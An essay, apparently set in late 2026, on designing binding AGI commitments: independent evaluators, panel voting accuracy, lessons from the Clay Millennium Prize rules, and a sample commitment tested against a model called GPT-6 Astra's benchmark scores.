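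The evaluators would also need the right to publish a verdict on any model, released or not. An internal OpenAI model produced the Navier–Stokes proof, and a company's first AGI could easily be unreleased too. Under Transluce's terms, evaluators could find that it met every criterion and be unable to tell the public. A yes or no with a list of scores reveals little about how a company trained its model, which is a good reason to exempt the verdict from redaction.

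Testing whether a system can do most economically valuable work would take lawyers, accountants and engineers as well as AI researchers. The evaluators would need money to hire them and to measure a human baseline. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. If nobody else can repeat a test, the public has to trust whoever ran it.

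Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who see only the finished model miss dangers that arise while the company is training it or using it internally. This matters less for an AGI claim, which is mostly about what the finished system can do. But evaluators inside the company could answer three questions that outsiders can't: whether the training data contained the test questions, whether the tested model is the one the company is making claims about, and how many times the company ran a test before reporting a score.

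Dividing the work therefore makes sense. A benchmark's authors could run the test, embedded evaluators could answer those three questions, and a separate panel could apply the criterion to the results. If the losing side refused to accept the consequence, a court could enforce it. Each group would do only what it is good at, and a company would find it harder to influence all of them than just one.

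### Five judges and one set of data

A panel can be much more reliable than its members. The French mathematician Condorcet showed in 1785 that if judges are right more often than not and err independently, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows. For example, if five independent judges are each right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time.

Now suppose that all five rely on test results supplied by the developer. The results are misleading 10% of the time, and every judge then reaches the wrong verdict. When the results are sound, each judge is right 89% of the time, so each is still right 80% of the time overall. The majority is now right only 89% of the time, and adding judges cannot raise that above 90%. If the results are misleading 20% of the time and the judges make no other mistakes, the panel is no better than one judge.

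| Judges' evidence | One judge | Five judges | Eleven judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 80% | 94% | 99% |
| Shared, misleading 10% of the time | 80% | 89% | 90% |
| Shared, misleading 20% of the time, with no other errors | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Money is therefore better spent on a second, independent set of tests than on six more judges. It also helps if the judges write down their verdicts before discussing them, so that one confident judge can't sway the others.

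The way people choose a panel can also cancel its advantage. If each side appoints one judge and those two choose a third, the appointed judges may always vote for their own side. If they do, the third judge decides every case, so the panel is right only as often as that one person. Kapor and Kurzweil's committee has this structure, but it reduces the danger by leaving the verdict to three other judges.

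### The Clay prizes and the Yang–Mills committee

Mathematicians have experience of fixing a judging procedure long before anyone needs it. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems and published rules for awarding the money:

1. A solver doesn't apply to the institute. The solution first has to appear in a respected refereed journal or another form that the institute's scientific advisers accept.
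2. Two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept the solution.
3. The advisers then appoint a committee that includes at least two outside experts on the problem.
4. The advisers consider its report and make a recommendation, and the institute's directors make the final decision.

The rules also cover awkward cases. If a counterexample defeats only the exact wording of a problem, the institute can pay a small prize and keep the million-dollar prize for the underlying problem. If a solution depends heavily on someone else's earlier work, the committee can recommend sharing the credit. If the advisers can't reach a clear decision, they can recommend awarding nothing.

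The Clay Mathematics Institute's rules for awarding its Millennium Prize worked even though Grigori Perelman never sent his proof of the Poincaré conjecture to a journal. He posted it online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians checked it and published detailed accounts. In 2010 the institute offered him the prize, which he turned down.

In a second, much quicker case, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof, found by AI, on 26 October 2026 that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November.

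The proof solves half of one of the Clay problems. The other half, the "mass gap", is to prove that the theory's lightest particle has a mass above zero, and it was still open in late November. The institute specified both parts in 2000, so nobody has to argue about whether half a solution deserves the prize. Even a complete solution published today couldn't win before late 2028.

An AGI commitment could borrow much of this, including outside experts, a rule for half-successes and a stated default. But mathematicians already agree on what makes a proof correct. If two of them disagree about a step, they can go through it line by line until one changes their mind, and a computer can now do much of the checking. A panel of five AI experts, however, could accept every one of Astra's scores and still split three to two over whether it is AGI, because they disagree about the standard. The panel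 could do the same job as the Yang–Mills committee only if the commitment had already fixed the tests and pass marks.

"General acceptance" would also be a poor condition for declaring AGI. It works in mathematics because sceptics eventually run out of errors to look for. But someone who defines AGI differently never has to concede, so a few determined sceptics could block a verdict indefinitely.

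### Procedure

The panel also needs rules for when the evidence is thin or its judges disagree. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inadequate. A company that wants to declare AGI should have to show that its system meets the criterion, and a company that wants to avoid a safety duty should have to show that its model is below the threshold. Both rules put the burden on the party that has the evidence. American courts can let jurors assume that evidence a party destroyed would have hurt its case. Similarly, if a company refuses to allow a test, the panel could count it as failed when the company is claiming AGI and as passed when the company is denying that a safety duty applies. The panel shouldn't apply this rule to evidence that it has seen but the public hasn't.

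If a panel needs more than a bare majority, the default matters more. Suppose five independent judges, each right 80% of the time, have to decide whether a system is AGI, and the answer is no unless enough of them say yes:

| Votes needed | A real AGI passes | A system that isn't AGI passes |
|---|---|---|
| Three of five | 94% | 6% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |

Requiring four votes nearly eliminates false declarations, but the panel then rejects a quarter of real AGIs. That may be acceptable if a declaration would end a valuable licence. A safety duty should instead apply unless four judges are satisfied that the model is below the threshold.

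Deadlines need to be shorter than in mathematics, because a proof is the same after two years but an AI system may no longer be available. OpenAI, for example, had withdrawn GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen ran their longer Turing tests. The judges might have 90 days to reach a verdict, after which the default would take effect. The company would have to keep the exact version the judges tested available until the appeal period ended. Someone other than the company should also be able to start the process.

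Payment is the easiest problem to solve in principle. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, while acknowledging that pooled or government money would be better. According to 春夏冬, Anthropic pays directly because no such fund exists yet. METR took no payment for its November assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, though in both cases the company being evaluated supplies computing. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still go easy on a company to be invited back.

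Judges would cost little compared with the money that could depend on their decision. Five judges working 30 days each at $2,000 a day would cost $300,000. Under the October 2025 terms, verifying AGI a year earlier could have been worth $10 billion to OpenAI. Both sides could pay the judges' fees into an account before the case began, and the judges would receive the same amount whatever they decided.

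Under Anthropic's standard, evaluators hold no shares in the company and don't depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's protocols add cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts. A panel on AGI would also need a rule for reputational conflicts of interest. A researcher who has spent years insisting that AGI is decades away, or that it has already arrived, would be embarrassed to rule otherwise. Excluding everyone with a published opinion would leave few competent judges, so the two sides could instead agree on a list of 15 people and draw five by lot.

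An appeal should go to people who did not make the original decision. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, which is part of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That may be enough for a six-week pilot, but not for a ruling worth billions.

The grounds for appeal should also be narrow, such as a broken rule, an undisclosed conflict or new evidence. If a company can ask another panel of five to vote again, the chance that a system that isn't AGI passes at least once rises from 6% to 11%. The Clay rules allow the advisers to reconsider a rejected solution when new information emerges, but only after another two years. For AI, a few months would be long enough, and the company would probably have a newer model to submit by then.

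## A complete commitment, written out and applied to GPT-6 Astra

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society published the closest thing so far to an evaluation of Brockman's and Huang's claims. Neither man had named a definition or a test, so the Society collected tests that researchers had proposed since Turing's and compared Astra's public results with them.

Machines would pass Nils Nilsson's employment test if they could do the jobs that people do for a living. A robot would pass the robot student test by earning a university degree. It would pass the coffee test, which Scientific American traces to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, by walking into a stranger's home and making coffee. The collection also includes learning Atari games, driving a car, DeepMind's levels and the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet.

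Astra itself had been tested on ARC-AGI-3 and on benchmarks for mathematics, computer use, programming, science and professional work. For the Turing test and the Lovelace test, the Society cites "Prior GPT evidence", which comes from earlier models. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something that its designers can't explain from how they built it. Nobody had tested Astra directly on some other abilities. For example, OpenAI's launch results include nothing on robots. The Society considers the results evidence on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence, but says that no generally accepted test for AGI exists.

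Comparing a model with every proposal helps avoid picking the favourable ones, but an old proposal may still not fit a new kind of system. Engineers can rarely explain from a neural network's design why it produced a particular sentence, so a modern model might pass the Lovelace test with almost anything it writes. Evidence from earlier models also needs care, because a newer model isn't better at everything. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis found that Astra had got worse at banking support, scientific Python and long-context reasoning.

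The Society is stricter about achievements by other systems. It treats the Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a stronger internal model, as evidence of what OpenAI can build but not of what Astra can do. This must be right for a claim about a single system, because otherwise a company could combine one model's mathematics, another's driving and a third's conversation, and declare AGI without having one system that could do all three.

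### A definition from August 2025

Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* applies a definition that the research firm had published thirteen months earlier. Forrester defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent AGI", between 2026 and 2030, and its analysts now say that Astra has reached it.

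They deserve credit for committing early and for admitting that Astra only just qualifies. But they had set no tests or pass marks, and judged the result themselves. The stage also fits the definition poorly, because a competent AGI needs to work only within a specific domain and under close supervision. A system could therefore reach stage one of AGI without being autonomous or general.

The evidence comes from several set-ups. Forrester's analysts credit Astra with tool-building because it wrote its own software libraries while playing ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize observed this with a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let Astra run code. Neither of the two well-known scores comes from that harness, and the people in the human baseline had no such help. Stage one also includes carrying out linked tasks over several days, and the analysts offer no evidence of that.

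Forrester accuses Marcus of helping to write one definition of AGI and then shifting the debate to the ten tasks in his bet. The dates don't support this, because Marcus agreed to the bet in December 2024, ten months before that definition came out. The complaint that almost no human could do several of the tasks is fair.

### A model commitment

The text below is an illustration that no company has adopted. It is written as if an AI developer were about to publish it, and it would cover only models that finish training after it is published.

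1. *Definition.* AGI is a single AI system that does mental work at a computer, including work it has to learn on the job, at least as well as the median adult who has the relevant skill.
2. *Tests and pass marks.* The system must score at least 70% on each of five benchmarks: FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3, OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench. It must also train for an unfamiliar office job for 20 working days and, ten days later, handle new cases at least as well as the median of 30 people who had the same training.
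3. *Test conditions.* Each benchmark's owner tests the version that customers can buy, with any feature open to all customers and none built for the test. The owner names the settings beforehand, runs the test once, spends at most $50,000 and gives no credit for unfinished tasks or game levels. The score in the owner's published table counts.
4. *Consequence.* If a system meets the criterion, the company calls it AGI within 30 days of the verdict. Nobody speaking for the company uses the word for a system that hasn't met it.
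5. *Adjudicator.* Five outside experts, drawn by lot from a list of 15 that the company and its critics agreed on, decide within 90 days. A yes takes four votes, and missing evidence counts as a no.
6. *Amendment.* The panel may replace a test if its questions leak, its answers are wrong or nobody can run it any more. It announces the change and the reason, and applies the new test only to models that finish training at least 90 days later. It reports the verdict under both the old and the new wording. The commitment ends on 31 December 2030.

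### Why each clause is there

Like DeepMind's levels, the definition leaves out physical work. It says "a single AI system" because of cases like the Navier–Stokes proof.

The five benchmarks cover different kinds of work, but none tests whether a system can learn a job over several weeks. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Astra, gives an example of what separate tasks can miss. An AI that managed a San Francisco shop by itself fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too readily, and lost $62,000 in four months.

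Naming exact benchmarks matters because two tests of similar work can give conflicting results. TNW reports that, in Artificial Analysis's results, Astra scored about 80 Elo points higher than its predecessor on long knowledge-work tasks, equivalent to beating it 61% of the time. But it lost about as many points on a benchmark weighted by economic value.

The system has to pass all six tests because the definition requires breadth. But if each test had the same 5% error rate as in the earlier ten-test example, 26% of real AGIs would fail at least one and miss the criterion.

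The 70% mark is the weakest part of the draft. OpenAI's launch table compares Astra only with other models, so the draft uses 70% in place of human baselines, which someone should measure first. The mark is probably far too strict for FrontierMath, since few people could solve many of its problems, and it may be too lenient for routine office work.

The test conditions are strict because published scores often depend on who ran the test and how. OpenAI notes that its figures are the maximum at any reasoning effort. Its table lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 18.1% on AutomationBench, but Wade Foster of Zapier, which owns the benchmark, gave 28.8% in a post that eChai Ventures republished. With a pass mark of 25%, whether Sol passed would depend on which figure was used. Two figures for the standard harness came even from within ARC Prize, 62.7% in its official table and 66% in a post by Chollet, so the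 draft specifies the official table.

The consequence prevents the company from announcing AGI early for publicity or staying silent when an announcement would be inconvenient. It involves no payment, so nobody gains billions of dollars from a finding of AGI. The adjudicator clause combines the safeguards described in the previous section, and its default puts the burden of proof on the company making the claim.

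The amendment clause has to allow repairs to the commitment without letting anyone change it to make a particular model pass or fail, so it lists the acceptable grounds for amendment in advance. A high score isn't one of them. If the company finds the tests too easy, it can write a harder commitment for the future, but it has to honour the old one until 2030.

The timing of a revision matters as much as the grounds for it. Artificial Analysis revised its index the day after publishing Astra's results. Under this clause, the revised index would apply only to models that finished training at least 90 days later, and Astra would keep its old score. The delay makes it harder for the company to press the panel for a change that suits a model it has already tested privately. If nobody can run the old test, the panel would have to record that part of the old verdict as undecided. Because the commitment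 has an end date, the company must either renew it or drop it openly.

### Astra's results

The table compares Astra's published results with the draft. Most of them don't strictly meet its test conditions.

| Test | Published result | Against a mark of 70% | Does the result meet the test conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 97.6% | Pass | No, it is the best of several settings |
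| ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | Pass | Nearly, since Astra passed at every setting with OpenAI's features on |
| OSWorld 2.0 | 72.6% | Pass | No, it includes partial credit and covers only offline tasks |
| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% | Fail | No, it is the best of several settings |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% | Fail | Nearly, since Zapier ran it at maximum effort |
| 20-day job trial | None | No data | – |

When a score is the best of several settings, a failing score is stronger evidence than a passing one. If Astra's best setting reached only 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a setting chosen beforehand would be unlikely to reach the 70% mark. The FrontierMath result is so far above its mark that the choice of setting probably doesn't matter there either.

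OSWorld 2.0 is the doubtful case because Astra could have earned its 72.6% either by finishing most tasks or by getting partway through many of them. If it averaged 30% credit on the tasks it left unfinished, it completed only about 61% of all the tasks. To have completed 70%, it must have averaged no more than about 9% on the others. Astra would therefore probably fail under the draft's rule, but only the task-by-task results could confirm this.

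The job trial doesn't have even an approximate score, because nobody has published a test of whether Astra can improve at a job over several weeks. Astra did well on a test of finding details in very long texts, and OpenAI has given it a way to keep notes during long programming sessions. But Forrester observes that what Astra learned in the ARC-AGI-3 games was lost when each run ended.

Astra therefore doesn't meet this criterion, and the missing results couldn't change that, because failing AutomationBench is enough by itself. TNW quotes Mike Knoop of the ARC Prize Foundation as writing, more cautiously, that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". His wording suits a general judgement about AGI better, because failing one company's checklist doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

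### Changing one choice at a time

Suppose the company had instead required a system to pass any three of the five benchmarks, with no job trial. The next table shows the verdict under both rules, assuming the published scores are accurate.

| Pass mark | Harness for ARC-AGI-3 | All six tests required | Any three of the five benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | Provider Adapter | Not AGI | AGI |
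| 75% | Provider Adapter | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| 70% | Standard | Not AGI | Not AGI |
| 40% | Provider Adapter | Undecided | AGI |

Astra counts as AGI under the looser rule with a pass mark of 70% and the adapter. Raising the mark to 75% reverses this result because Astra then fails OSWorld 2.0. Switching to the standard harness, which lowers its ARC-AGI-3 score to 62.7%, also reverses it, as does requiring Astra to pass all the tests.

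The stricter rule is more stable, since none of these changes makes Astra AGI under it. With a mark of 40%, the result would depend entirely on the job trial, and the draft counts missing evidence as a no. The stability comes mainly from one low score and one test that nobody has run, so it doesn't show that the stricter rule is a better definition.

A drafter can find the pass mark at which the verdict changes directly from the scores. If a system has to pass three of five benchmarks, only its third-highest score matters, which for Astra is 72.6% with the adapter and 62.7% with the standard harness. If it has to pass all five, only its lowest score matters, which is 41.4% with either harness. Publishing these figures with the verdict would show readers how close the decision was.

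The pass mark also has to include a required success rate. According to Huxiu, Astra can work independently on tasks of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but only on tasks of 70 minutes at 80%. If the commitment were to declare AGI once a model could do a full day's work alone, Astra would qualify at the 50% rate but fall far short at 80%.

Huxiu also argues that disagreement over Astra proves AGI hasn't arrived, because its arrival would end the argument. But the verdicts in the table differ even though the model's abilities are the same throughout, so people who prefer different rules could keep disagreeing about a much stronger model.

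The verdict above only illustrates the procedure, because a commitment written after the results has none of the evidential force of one made before them. Anyone writing one now can see that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 and set the pass mark at 70% so that it passes or 75% so that it fails.

Old results are still useful for checking a draft that will apply to future models. Suppose someone proposes a mark of 50% on any three of the five benchmarks. In OpenAI's table, GPT-5.6 Sol passes, with 83.0% on FrontierMath, 65.7% on OSWorld 2.0 and 53.6% on Agents' Last Exam. Claude Opus 5 passes on the same three. If the drafter wouldn't call both models AGI, the mark is too low or the rule is too loose.

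### Drafting faults

A good way to find faults in the draft is to have an enthusiast and a sceptic independently apply it to three older models. Wherever their verdicts differ, the wording needs work. The table lists common faults and how to recognise them.

| Fault | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The definition doesn't specify which work counts | Two people agree on every fact but not on the verdict | Ana and Ben on OpenAI's charter |
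| No named system | Supporters cite another model's achievements | The Navier–Stokes proof |
| No pass mark | Both sides quote the same score | Astra's 41.4% on AutomationBench |
| Open test conditions | One model has two defensible scores | ARC-AGI-3 with two harnesses |
| Mixed test conditions | The passes come from runs with different tools | Forrester's verdict on Astra |
| A mark that is too low | Models already on sale pass | 50% on any three of the five benchmarks |
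| An average that hides a gap | A system passes with a zero in one ability | Nine perfect scores and no long-term memory |
| No possible failure | The drafter can't name a result that would mean "no" | "Welcome to the AGI era" |
| A test that nobody has a reason to run | The question stays open long after the other parts become easy | Montezuma's Revenge |
| An interested judge | Whoever declares the result also profits from it | OpenAI's board under the 2019 contract |
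| A one-sided procedure | Only one party can ask for a verdict | The expert panel of October 2025 |
| No amendment rule | People ignore a condition that is still in force | The limit of ten SAT papers in training data |
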